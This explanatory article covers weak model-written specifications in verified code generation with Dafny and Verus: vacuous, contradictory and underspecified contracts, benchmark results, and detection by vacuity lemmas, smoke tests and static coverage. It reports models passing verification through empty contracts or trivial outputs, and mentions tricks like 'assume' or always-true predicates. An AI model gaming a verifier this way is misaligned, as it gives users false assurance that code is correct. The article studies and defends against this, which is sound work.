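# Weak model-written specifications in formally verified code generation

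## What a verifier proves, and what it leaves unproved

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a program behaves as a written specification requires. Testing runs a program on only some inputs, but a proof covers every input the specification allows. Programmers call the specification of a single function a contract. It has a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which relates the inputs to the result. It may also list what the function is allowed to modify and include a measure used to prove that it terminates. In the programming language Dafny, and in Rust with the tool Verus, the contract appears alongside the code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it.

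Formal verification by hand is slow. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof per line of code. Language models can now write the proofs, the code and the contracts. A verifier's acceptance shows only that the code meets the contract it was given, which may not be the contract that the person asking for the program intended. This gap always existed in principle, but it becomes a practical problem when a model writes the contract.

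### Contracts and Hoare triples

The notation behind these tools goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). A Hoare triple, now usually written {P} C {Q}, means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. (Hoare put the braces around the program instead.) The triple doesn't cover runs that start with P false. It also doesn't guarantee that C finishes, so Dafny requires a separate proof of termination.

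Leino's *Dafny* (2010), which introduced the language, gives the integer square root as an example. The precondition, after the keyword `requires`, is that n is not negative. The postcondition, after `ensures`, is that the result r satisfies r² ≤ n < (r+1)². Together they determine r for every valid n without specifying how to compute it. The caller must establish the precondition, and the method's body must establish the postcondition. Dafny verifies each method separately and, at a call, uses only the called method's contract, so the caller can't rely on any property of the result that the contract omits.

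Hoare considered a program's most important property to be whether it does what its user intends. Hoare's method can establish this only if assertions about the values of variables capture the intention, and only if the compiler and hardware behave as the axioms assume. The paper's worked example is a division program that subtracts repeatedly. Hoare proves that the quotient and remainder reconstruct the original number and that the remainder is smaller than the divisor, then describes this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

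A smaller example will do for most purposes: a method that returns the maximum r of a non-empty sequence s. A correct contract is that no element of s exceeds r, and that r is an element of s. In Dafny:

```dafny
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= r
  ensures r in s
{
  r := s[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |s|
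    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= r
    invariant r in s
  {
    if s[i] > r { r := s[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here `|s|` is the length of the sequence and `==>` means "implies". Dafny joins the two `ensures` clauses with "and", according to the *Specifications* chapter of its manual. For the sequence [3, 1, 2], the first clause allows 3, but also 4 or 100. The second allows 1, 2 or 3, so only 3 satisfies both.

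### From annotated code to proof obligations

Dafny verifies this method without running it. As Leino describes the process, Dafny translates the program into a simpler language called Boogie, in such a way that if the Boogie program is correct, the Dafny program is too. The Boogie tool then generates logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. To prove an obligation, Z3 searches for values that would make it false. If it can show that there are none, the obligation holds. If it can neither show this nor find such values, the verifier reports an error, even though the program may be correct.

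The verifier derives the formulas by working through the code, as Hoare's rule for assignment illustrates. For a claim about x to hold after `x := f`, the same claim with f in place of x must hold before it. So if i ≤ |s| is to hold after `i := i + 1`, then i + 1 ≤ |s| must hold before it. The loop condition i < |s| guarantees this.

Loops are harder, because nobody knows in advance how many times they will run. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. Write I(i, r) for the three invariants of `Max` taken together, and Q(r) for its postcondition. The main obligations are then:

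- On entry: $|s| > 0 \Rightarrow I(1, s[0])$.
- For each pass: $I(i, r) \land i < |s| \Rightarrow I(i+1, r')$, where $r'$ is the larger of $r$ and $s[i]$.
- On exit: $I(i, r) \land i \geq |s| \Rightarrow Q(r)$.

When the loop exits, its condition has failed, so i ≥ |s|, and with the invariant i ≤ |s| this means i = |s|. "None of the first i elements exceeds r" then becomes "no element exceeds r", which is the first `ensures` clause. Dafny also has to prove that every index is within range and that the loop ends, which follows from |s| − i shrinking with each pass.

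Verus takes much the same route for Rust (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023). It computes a verification condition from the preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and sends it to Z3. Verus sorts all code into specification, proof and executable code. It erases the first two, called "ghost code", before compilation, so verification adds no run-time checks. The paper's introductory example computes Fibonacci numbers. Its postcondition is that the result equals `fibo(n)`, a mathematical function defined in the same file, and its precondition is that this number fits into 64 bits. To rule out overflow, the proof needs the fact that Fibonacci numbers never decrease. Z3 could not find the inductive argument for this by itself, so the programmer writes it as a lemma.

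Lemmas, invariants and assertions are proof aids. They are easy to confuse with the contract because they appear in the same file in nearly the same syntax. Dafny's compiler also drops both the proof aids and the contract from the executable, according to the dafny-lang community's *Dafny Reference Manual*. The two differ in the effect of a mistake. Without the invariant `r in s` in `Max`, Dafny reports that it cannot prove the second postcondition, although the code is right. It also reports an error if an invariant is false. Because the verifier checks proof aids, a bad one can make a proof fail but cannot get bad code accepted, whereas a bad contract may produce no error.

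Verification languages, however, have commands that switch off checking, such as Dafny's `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a statement as true without proof. Some of what looks like helper code is also part of the contract. For example, redefining `fibo` changes what the postcondition means without touching the `ensures` line. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a model writes Dafny code and repairs it using the verifier's error messages, guards against both problems. A filter rejects `assume` and similar commands, and a second model looks for tricks such as rewriting a predicate so that it is always true.

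### Stronger and weaker contracts

Contracts for the same function can be compared by strength. A contract with precondition P and postcondition Q is at least as strong as one with P₀ and Q₀ if

$$P_0 \Rightarrow P \quad \text{and} \quad P_0 \land Q \Rightarrow Q_0.$$

In words, it admits every input that the other admits and, on those inputs, allows no output that the other forbids. The definition comes from work on software libraries, where researchers needed to know whether an existing component could replace the one a programmer had asked for. Fischer and Snelting give it in this form in *Reuse by Contract*.

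Any code that meets the stronger contract also meets the weaker one. An input that satisfies P₀ also satisfies P, so the code's guarantee applies and Q holds at the end. P₀ still holds of the input, which a Dafny method cannot reassign, and P₀ and Q together give Q₀. Hoare's "rules of consequence" contain the core of this argument. They allow a proved triple's postcondition to be replaced by any condition it implies, and its precondition by any condition that implies it. Weakening a contract therefore never shrinks the set of programs that satisfy it, and usually enlarges that set. Anyone with a rejected program can thus get it accepted either by changing the program or by weakening the contract.

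The contract of `Max` is stronger than a version that lacks `r in s`. Both have the same preconditions, but the full contract requires that no element exceeds `r` and that `r` is an element, while the shorter one requires only the first condition. Any result that satisfies the full contract therefore satisfies the shorter one, but for [3, 1, 2] the shorter one also allows 100, which the full contract forbids.

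The second condition needs P₀, as a more generous contract shows. Suppose a contract has no precondition and requires the maximum when s is non-empty and 0 when s is empty. It should count as stronger than the contract of `Max`, since it serves all the same callers and some others. But on the empty sequence it gives r = 0, while the postcondition of `Max` requires r to be an element of s, which has none. The implication between the postconditions therefore fails when checked on all inputs, because of an input that `Max` never admitted. Fischer and Snelting restrict the comparison to inputs satisfying P₀ for this reason. *Specification Matching of Software Components* (Zaremski and Wing, 1997) defines a "plug-in match" with no such restriction, and a "guarded" variant that assumes P instead. Here P is always true, so that guard excludes nothing and the generous contract still fails. Two papers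 can therefore both report that they compared contracts by implication and disagree about the same pair.

An extra `ensures` clause can only strengthen a contract, but an extra `requires` clause can only weaken it, because the code does not have to meet the postconditions on inputs that violate the `requires` clause.

Many papers grade contracts as "sound" and "complete", but they use the words in opposite ways, so "too weak" and "too strong" are plainer terms. If a contract is treated as a set of claims about the correct program, it is sound when all the claims are true (not too strong) and complete when no needed claim is missing (not too weak). If it is treated as a filter on outputs, it is sound when it accepts only correct outputs (not too weak) and complete when it accepts all correct outputs (not too strong). A combined score for both properties means the same under either reading,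 but separate scores do not. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) report a combined score in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in the proof language Lean, where OpenAI's o3 wrote a sound and complete specification 52.3% of the time.

### Who writes the contract

The value of a verifier's acceptance depends on which parts of the file the model was free to choose. Research on models and verifiers uses three arrangements, and success rates in one are a poor guide to those in another.

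Sometimes a person writes the contract and the model writes code to meet it, along with any proof aids the verifier needs. The benchmark that Breen and colleagues built for AxDafny works this way, at least from the solving model's side, because the contract exists before the model starts. It has 250 competition problems, each with an English description and a Dafny contract. AxDafny got 56.4% of them accepted, against 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. A model acting as judge flagged 14 of the 250 contracts for errors of meaning, and the team revised those before release. During a run, AxDafny checks that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still in the file. That check alone would miss an added `requires` clause, which weakens the contract, but the benchmark's acceptance rule also forbids any change to the supplied specification.

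Breen and colleagues also compiled the accepted solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory. None gave a wrong answer, though some of those that ran out of time might have done so if they had finished. The contracts had generally put no limit on running time. This is still roughly what one would hope to see when the contract comes from outside, since the code met the contract and fell short on requirements the contract did not include.

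In a narrower task, the model writes only the proof, for code and a contract that already exist. DafnyBench removes the invariants and assertions from 782 verified programs, and the model must restore enough of them for verification to succeed. AxDafny succeeded on 725. *AutoVerus* (2024) is a system for the same kind of task in Rust. If `assume` and similar shortcuts are forbidden, the model cannot change what the verifier's acceptance means in this task.

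In the remaining arrangement, the model receives a description in ordinary language and writes the code, contract and proof. This was still uncommon in 2025, when Ye and colleagues knew of only two earlier works that covered all three tasks. Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tried it in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, using seven open-weight models on 11 problems from an online programming judge. Gemma 4-31B reached a verification rate of 90.91% (10 of 11 problems) when the prompt included the method's signature and the verifier's errors were fed back for repair.

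That number cannot be read like AxDafny's 56.4%. When the contract is fixed in advance, a program has to meet a condition that somebody chose without reference to it, and most wrong programs will fail. The contract can have faults, as those 14 did, but they are not fitted to the program under test. When the model writes both the code and the contract, it only needs the two to agree, and this is always possible because every program meets some contract, even if only one that is always true. Agreement alone therefore shows very little about the code. The proof is as rigorous as before, but it lacks the independent standard that made it worth having. Only the English description still comes from outside the model, and the verifier does not check the code against it.

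Tan compares writing verified software with proving theorems in mathematics, where a model usually starts from a fixed statement and supplies only the proof. A model that writes verified software from scratch has to keep the code, specification and proof consistent, and each can fail separately. The code can compile but not do what was intended, and a specification can pass verification even if it is empty.

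Erfan and colleagues call the empty case "vacuous verification". Because of it, they supplemented the verifier by comparing the programs' output with accepted answers from uDebug, a site where competitive programmers share difficult test inputs. Those answers don't depend on the contract the model wrote.

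## Contracts that any program satisfies

The vacuous verification that Erfan and colleagues guarded against has an exact definition, and applying it takes no judgement about what anybody intended. Write P(x) for the precondition on an input x, and Q(x, y) for the postcondition that relates x to an output y. A contract is vacuous when every output is acceptable on every admitted input:

$$\forall x, y:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, y).$$

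If a contract's postcondition Q(a, b) is true for every admitted input a and every output b, any program satisfies the contract. Conversely, if Q(a, b) is false for some admitted input a and some output b, a program that always returns b breaks the contract. This condition doesn't depend on the code, so one can test a contract for vacuity before any code exists.

A program with a vacuous contract can still fail verification, because Dafny separately checks array indices and termination. Passing these checks shows that the program won't crash on a bad array index or loop forever, but not that it computes a maximum or sorts a list.

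### Forms of vacuous contract

The plainest form is a method with no `ensures` clause, which has the same effect as the postcondition "true". Dafny accepts this version of `Max`:

```dafny
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |s| > 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

Adding a clause changes nothing if the clause is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever the values. Few people would write `r == r`, but a slip in a range has the same effect:

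```dafny
  ensures forall k :: |s| <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= r
```

No k is both at least |s| and less than |s|, so this holds for every r. It differs from the first clause of the correct contract only in its lower bound, which should be 0.

A tautology can also sit behind a name:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(s: seq<int>, r: int) { true }

method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |s| > 0
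  ensures MaxCorrect(s, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

This is harder to spot in review because the method's own contract looks tidy and the fault is in a definition that may be in another file.

A precondition that no input meets also makes a contract vacuous. The following method should return the largest element of a list that stores its largest element first:

```dafny
method Top(h: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
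  requires |h| > 0
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < |h| ==> h[k] < h[0]
  ensures r == h[0]
{
  r := 7;
}
```

The second `requires` clause is false for every non-empty list, though each clause looks reasonable. The range of k includes 0, so the second clause requires h[0] < h[0]. The verifier assumes the precondition when it checks the body, and any claim follows from a contradiction, including that 7 equals h[0].

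In a larger verified program, this mistake would show up at the first call, because the caller must prove the precondition and can't. A file with a single function has no caller to expose it. Unverified code can also call the compiled method without proving the precondition, and the method will return 7.

A contract can be vacuous even when its precondition is satisfiable and its postcondition is not a tautology. Suppose `Max` has `requires |s| > 0` and, as its only postcondition, `ensures |s| == 0 ==> r in s`. No result would satisfy the postcondition on an empty list, so it isn't always true. But the precondition excludes empty lists, and any result satisfies the postcondition on all other lists. A model that writes one clause per case can produce such a contract by attaching a requirement to the wrong case.

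All these contracts go through the verifier's normal checks, unlike files with `assume` or the similar commands that AxDafny's filter rejects.

Some contracts are nearly vacuous. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a maximum function whose postcondition requires only that the result is at least 0. A program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] satisfies it. The contract does rule out a program that returns −1, but it rules out almost none of the mistakes that a programmer might make. It also forbids the right answer for a list of negative numbers. In a Rust function that returns an unsigned integer, `result >= 0` is fully vacuous, because the result can't be negative and the clause is always true.

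### Contradictions in a called function

A function's own contract can be sound and demanding and still prove nothing, if the function calls another whose contract is contradictory. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, a paper from Amazon, illustrate this with a search function:

```dafny
function {:axiom} Find(xs: seq<int>, x: int, beg: int, end: int): (i: int)
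  requires 0 <= beg < |xs| && 0 <= end < |xs|
  ensures beg < i < end
  ensures xs[i] == x

method CallFind() {
  var xs := [42, 43];
  var i := Find(xs, 47, 0, 1);
  assert xs[i] == 45;
}
```

`Find` should return the position of x strictly between two given positions. The call passes 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them, so no return value can meet the postcondition. Dafny still assumes the postcondition holds after the call, and from this contradiction it proves that the list [42, 43] contains 45. It would also prove any other claim made after the call, including a complete and correct postcondition for `CallFind`, and by default it gives no warning.

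The formula for vacuity doesn't catch this because `Find` has a satisfiable precondition and a postcondition that is meaningful for most calls. The contradiction appears only for particular arguments.

`Find` has no body, and the attribute `{:axiom}` makes Dafny assume its contract without proof. If `Find` had a body, Dafny would try to prove the postcondition for every admitted input and would fail, because a function that terminates has to return something. Such contradictions therefore come in through contracts that the verifier has not checked against code. Dafny (2023), the post that announced Dafny's detection feature, warns that they are easy to write by accident for external code or code that doesn't exist yet. A model that writes the contracts of its helper functions first runs the same risk until it has written the bodies.

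### Vacuity detection in model checking

Hardware engineers encountered this problem decades before language models wrote contracts. In model checking, a tool explores the possible states of a design, such as a processor's bus, to decide whether the design satisfies a formula in temporal logic, which expresses what happens always, eventually or next. A typical formula requires that every request eventually receives a grant. If a wiring mistake prevents the design from ever issuing a request, the formula still holds and the tool reports success.

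Beer and colleagues, at IBM's Haifa research laboratory, reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Each such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. In 2001 they defined vacuous passes in a way that a tool can test. A formula passes vacuously if some part of it can be replaced by any other formula without changing the result. In a design with no requests, "every request eventually receives a grant" would still pass if "receives a grant" were replaced by "stops the clock".

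*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that runs AI agents, summarises the later work on vacuity. In 2003, Kupferman and Vardi formalised the idea that a formula is vacuous when it holds but some part of it makes no difference to the outcome. Others extended vacuity detection to more kinds of formula, and it became a standard step in commercial model checkers.

Vacuity in this sense depends on the design as well as the formula, so the formula about requests becomes meaningful again once the wiring is fixed. A vacuous contract, in contrast, constrains no program. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* connects the two ideas by studying specifications that every system can only satisfy vacuously. It proves that these are exactly the specifications with a simpler equivalent. This class includes vacuous contracts, but also good contracts with one redundant clause. A tautology is the extreme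 case because it simplifies to "true".

Not every vacuous pass is a mistake. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers didn't regard all the detected cases as problems. For example, a specification may cover a situation that a particular design rules out on purpose. A person should likewise review vacuity warnings on contracts, although a postcondition that is entirely a tautology is probably a mistake.

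### Asking the verifier whether a contract is empty

With contracts, the verifier itself can do the detecting. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, write two extra claims for each generated Verus contract and ask Verus to prove them. One is that the precondition is equivalent to "false", and the other is that the postcondition is equivalent to "true". In Dafny, the second claim for the `Max` contract with a hidden tautology would be a lemma:

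```dafny
lemma PostconditionIsTrue(s: seq<int>, r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(s, r)
{ }
```

The lemma is that `MaxCorrect` holds for every list `s` and number `r`, with no program involved. If Dafny proves it, the postcondition places no constraint on the program. The proof would fail with the correct definition of `MaxCorrect`. To test a precondition, one writes a lemma that assumes it and concludes `false`.

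Unlike in ordinary verification, a successful proof here shows that the contract is defective. This makes the check weaker, because a failed proof doesn't rule out the defect. Solvers can also fail to prove true statements, especially those with quantifiers. Wang and colleagues state that neither a rejected proof attempt nor one that times out establishes the opposite claim.

Their test of the postcondition also leaves out the precondition, so an impossible precondition can't make the postcondition look like a tautology. But as a result, neither test catches the contract with `requires |s| > 0` and `ensures |s| == 0 ==> r in s`. A third lemma could state the formula for vacuity directly, assuming the precondition and concluding the postcondition for an arbitrary result. It would catch this contract and the other forms.

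Another way to check whether a contract is vacuous is to submit a program that ought to fail. If even one such program breaks the contract, the contract isn't vacuous. Breen and colleagues ran this test on the 250 contracts in their benchmark, and no placeholder implementation verified against any of them. Their tool could also generate a program that returned a constant or an empty value in 234 cases, and none of those programs verified either.

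Detecting contradictions like the one in `Find` requires a test inside the code. A smoke test inserts `assert false` at a chosen point and runs the verifier. The assertion should fail. If the verifier proves it, either the assumptions at that point contradict each other or the program never reaches that point. Certora, whose verifier checks smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), offers a version of this test. Its *Rule Sanity Checks* gives the example of a rule that requires x to be both greater than 2 and less than 1. According to Certora's *Checking Specifications*, vacuity in real projects often comes from a combination of requirements rather than from any single statement, as it did in `Top`.

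Smoke tests are limited by what the solver can prove. *No Smoke without Fire* (2024) describes the smoke tests in Frama-C, a verifier for C. The paper calls the method incomplete and compares it to testing. The method can reveal a contradiction but can't show that there is none.

### Static coverage

Dafny has offered a more informative check since version 4.4. It records the parts of a program that a proof has used. Tomb and Joshi call it static coverage, by analogy with test coverage, which records the parts that a set of tests has run.

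When Z3 shows that no values make an obligation false, it can also return an "unsatisfiable core", a list of the statements that were enough to reach that result. Dafny attaches a label to each assignment, assertion, precondition and so on, and reads off the labels in the core. Anything whose label is missing is uncovered, which means that it could change arbitrarily and the proof would still go through. What this implies depends on the kind of statement:

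- If the goal itself is uncovered, Z3 never needed to consider what it was supposed to prove. The assumptions contradict each other, or the program can't reach that point.
- An uncovered precondition is unnecessary for the proof.
- An uncovered assignment or return statement is either unreachable or free of any constraint from the contract.

For `CallFind`, Dafny warns that it used contradictory assumptions to prove the assertion and to prove that the index `i` is in range.

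The other kinds of gap show up in a binary search with no `ensures` clause. Binary search looks for a key in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain it. Dafny verifies that every index is within bounds, and the proof depends on the lines that calculate the midpoint but not on the return statements. The method could return any number and still verify, so the analysis marks the return statements as uncovered.

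When the method has a precondition that the list is sorted, Dafny also reports that precondition as unnecessary. The proof doesn't use it because the contract doesn't require the result to be correct. If a postcondition stated that the key is absent whenever the method returns −1, the proof would need the list to be sorted. A warning about an unnecessary precondition can therefore mean that a postcondition is missing, not that the precondition should be deleted.

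Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four Dafny code bases with 22,792 proof goals in total: two cryptographic libraries from Amazon Web Services, a project that isn't public, and Dafny's standard library. Total solver time rose by 20% to 73%. A few very hard proofs accounted for most of the increase, and the median proof took between 4% less time and 6% more. Recording coverage also made some proofs fail that had succeeded without it, and the number of failures across the four code bases rose from 6 to 28.

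The analysis produced 707 warnings, about three quarters of them for redundant assumptions or assertions. The most serious finding was a contradiction in the background axioms that Dafny adds to its proofs. It caused 69 warnings in one of the libraries, and Dafny's developers have since fixed it. Another 31 warnings came from deliberate proofs by contradiction, where the assumptions are supposed to conflict, and Dafny has an attribute to silence these. On the non-public project, coverage analysis produced 78 warnings. Smoke testing took longer and produced 2,897, too many for anyone to work through.

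Experts at a company that uses Dafny heavily wrote these programs, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often a language model writes contradictory contracts. The method also misses cases because Z3 doesn't guarantee that its list is as short as possible. The list can include a statement that isn't needed, and Dafny then gives no warning.

A nearly useless contract can also achieve full coverage. For example, a method whose whole body is `r := 0` satisfies the postcondition `r >= 0`. The proof depends on the assignment, since changing it to `r := -1` would violate the postcondition. Every line is therefore covered, even though the method returns 0 for every input, including [5, 3, 7].

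### *Verified but Vacuous*

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often model-written Dafny programs pass the verifier without a postcondition. They separate three properties that a single verification rate does not distinguish: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the program's contract refers to a separately written specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement. They check each property only on samples that passed the previous check, but a program can have any of the properties without the others.

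For the reference to a specification they propose a rule, the "ensures-binding gate". Let a method have postconditions E₁ to Eₙ, and let S be the file that holds the specification. The method passes if

$$n \geq 1 \;\land\; \exists i\; \exists p \in \mathrm{Preds}(S):\; p \in \mathrm{Ids}(E_i),$$

where Preds(S) is the set of predicates and functions that S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) is the set of names that occur in Eᵢ. In other words, the method must have an `ensures` clause, and at least one such clause must mention something from the specification file. The check reads the program's syntax and doesn't use the solver, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

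The rule came out of an audit of the group's own system, VCG, in which several model-driven agents write specifications, code and proofs. In some components, the specification file defined a sensible predicate, but no contract used it. The contract required only `result >= 0`, and the code returned 0. About 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the new rule, although the paper notes that checking this estimate would require the original records.

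The main experiment applied the rule to a different system. In 2025, Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published a method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times per problem on three collections of short programming problems: HumanEval (164 problems), LeetCodeDataset (228) and LiveCodeBench v6 (1,055).

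| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted samples with any `ensures` clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted samples that pass the binding rule | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the 99.1% figure does not measure how many programs were proved correct.

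The number is much weaker evidence of what models do when asked for a contract, because this prompt didn't ask for one. Its worked example, copied from the original approach, shows a Dafny method without a postcondition and a main program with `expect` statements, such as one stating that the result for a certain input should be 3. Dafny checks an `expect` statement when the program runs but assumes it is true during verification. The model copied the example's pattern. Vempaty and colleagues say this too, and they blame the use of verifier acceptance as a score, not the approach they reproduced. When prompts do ask for contracts, strictly vacuous ones seem rare. Wang and colleagues could prove vacuity for only 104 of 7,081 accepted Verus programs.

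Most of the programs without postconditions were correct, though the verifier did little to ensure this. On HumanEval's basic tests, 94.2% of them passed, compared with 80.2% of the 86 programs that had an `ensures` clause. The other two collections showed smaller gaps in the same direction. A vacuous contract is therefore no evidence of faulty code. The gaps don't show that writing a contract makes code worse, because the model may have written postconditions mostly for harder problems.

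The last row of the table is harder to interpret than the one above it because the binding rule can reject correct contracts and accept meaningless ones. The correct contract for `Max` fails the rule because it mentions no predicate from a specification file. The contract `ensures MaxCorrect(s, r)` passes, even if the body of `MaxCorrect` is `true`. Some of the HumanEval programs that account for the drop from 5.3% to 1.9% may therefore have good contracts. The paper acknowledges this and describes the rule as a check of a convention used in systems that keep specifications and code in separate files. It also used only one model and leaves open how far the results carry over to others.

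In a second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues tested programs that all pass the rule. VCG applies the rule during generation, so each of the 18,008 verified components it produced in the study refers to its specification. For two collections of Rust problems, they ran hidden tests on the samples in which every component was verified. On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 basic problems, 124 of 1,080 samples (11.48%) failed. On the LeetCode problems from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

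A weak specification could explain such a failure, but so could an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, a fault in the code that connects the program to the tests, a wrong expected answer, or a time limit. The paper lists these alternatives but doesn't rank them. Time limits are especially suspect because, in the AxDafny results, no verified program failed its tests by giving a wrong answer. The failure rates also miss weak contracts whose code happens to be right, so they are neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of weak contracts. A more direct method is to run the postcondition on right and wrong answers, as VeriContest's Post2Exe check does.

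### Why passing a vacuity check is a low bar

A contract is not vacuous if it forbids at least one output on one input. For `Max`, the postcondition `r != 17` is enough. Vacuous contracts are the weakest among those with the same precondition. A vacuity check tells them apart from stronger contracts but doesn't measure how much stronger those are. Certora calls its own tool's vacuity check useful but a poor measure of coverage, and refers users to mutation testing instead.

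The check is still worth running because it needs no reference contract, test cases or task description, and when the verifier does prove a contract vacuous, the result is certain. Failures are also easy to act on, although some are intentional. According to Dafny, programmers often leave code unspecified because they only want a proof that it won't crash.

It also matters whether the check looks at the whole contract or at each clause. Suppose a model writes this for `Max`:

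```dafny
  ensures forall k :: |s| <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= r
  ensures r in s
```

For the input [3, 1, 2], the contract forbids the result 100, so it isn't vacuous as a whole, and a vacuity check of the complete postcondition finds no problem. But the contract allows 1. Checking each clause separately would show that the first is a tautology, which would help someone find the incorrect bound. If the model had omitted that clause, the contract would mean the same thing, but a vacuity check would have nothing to flag.

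## Contracts that leave out part of the task

A contract for `Max` whose only effective constraint is `r in s` passes a vacuity check, but it accepts a program that always returns the first element of the list. Such a contract is underspecified, meaning that it constrains the code but still permits some behaviour that violates the intent.

As a formula, let D(x) mean that the program should handle input x, and let I(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable answer for x. A contract permits output y on input x whenever P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), so it permits a wrong answer if

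$$\exists x, y:\; D(x) \land (P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, y)) \land \neg I(x, y).$$

Unlike vacuity, underspecification depends on D and I, which usually exist only in an English description or in somebody's head. Showing that a contract is underspecified therefore requires information from outside the file, such as a test case with a known answer.

Underspecification seems to be much more common than vacuity. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for Dafny, sorts 115 failures into 60 weak contracts, 51 that Dafny could not verify and 4 trivial ones. The 60 include some cases where the comparison with a reference contract failed for technical reasons, such as a parse error, so the true number of weak contracts is probably lower, though it would have to be below 4 for trivial contracts to outnumber them.

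### Three contracts with a clause missing

A common bug in a maximum function is to start from 0 instead of from the first element. Without `r in s`, Dafny accepts it:

```dafny
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= r
{
  r := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |s|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= r
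  {
    if s[i] > r { r := s[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

For [−3, −1, −2] this method returns 0, which is at least as large as every element but isn't in the list. The second invariant holds on entry because no k satisfies 0 ≤ k < 0, and each pass preserves it as in the correct version. If the contract also had `ensures r in s`, the proof would fail. The method returns the correct maximum for any list with a non-negative element, so tests on positive numbers would miss the bug too.

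The next contract, for sorting, requires a result of the right length in ascending order:

```dafny
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (t: seq<int>)
  ensures |t| == |s|
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |t| ==> t[i] <= t[j]
{
  t := seq(|s|, i => 0);
}
```

The body produces a row of zeros, which satisfies a contract that only requires ascending order. Adding the clause `multiset(t) == multiset(s)` rules this out, because a multiset records how many times each element occurs, so the output `t` must contain exactly the elements of the input `s`. Weaker clauses still allow wrong results. If the contract instead requires every element of `t` to occur in `s`, the method can return [1, 1, 1] for [3, 1, 2]. If it also requires every element of `s` to occur in `t`, the method can return [1, 2, 2] for [2, 1, 1].

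*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports an example in Lean. The task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The contract required that the result be sorted and that every x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. A model's solution returned the empty list for every input and passed verification. If x is missing from the result, it occurs there zero times, so both sides of the "exactly when" are false and the condition holds. The contract therefore permits any sorted selection from the input without duplicates, even though the second clause looks like a requirement to keep every element.

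A search can avoid its contract by always reporting failure:

```dafny
method Search(s: seq<int>, key: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures i != -1 ==> 0 <= i < |s| && s[i] == key
{
  i := -1;
}
```

The postcondition is an implication whose left-hand side depends on the program's return value. A program can make the left-hand side false by returning −1, the conventional answer for "not found", and so satisfy the postcondition even when `key` is in `s`. The missing clause `i == -1 ==> key !in s` would rule this out. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) describes the same omission in a contract from an existing Dafny collection, which covered only successful outcomes until someone added a postcondition for failure.

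Newer models also leave out conditions, though less basic ones. In one contest problem from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the program has to form the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a contract that checks whether the sides are valid but not whether another rectangle has a smaller ratio. In another problem, two numbers must have no common factor, but the same model required only that they not both be even, so its contract accepts 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3.

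### Contracts that permit several answers

With the missing clause restored, `Search` may still return either 0 or 1 for the key 7 in the list [7, 7]. This is a fault if the task is to find the first occurrence, but not if any occurrence will do.

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a contract weak if it permits more than one output for some admitted input, and strong if it permits exactly one output for every admitted input. This definition does not depend on intent, so a tool can often prove whether a contract is weak or strong without knowing the task. The result can differ from underspecification in both directions. `Search` counts as weak even when any position is acceptable, and a contract that permits only one output counts as strong even if that output is wrong. Silva and colleagues found one strong but wrong contract in a hand-labelled collection. But if a task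 has a single right answer for every input, a weak contract for it is underspecified.

One example is a method that should return the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its only postcondition is that the result is not negative. A method whose whole body is `result := 0` therefore also verifies, although the original code returns 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

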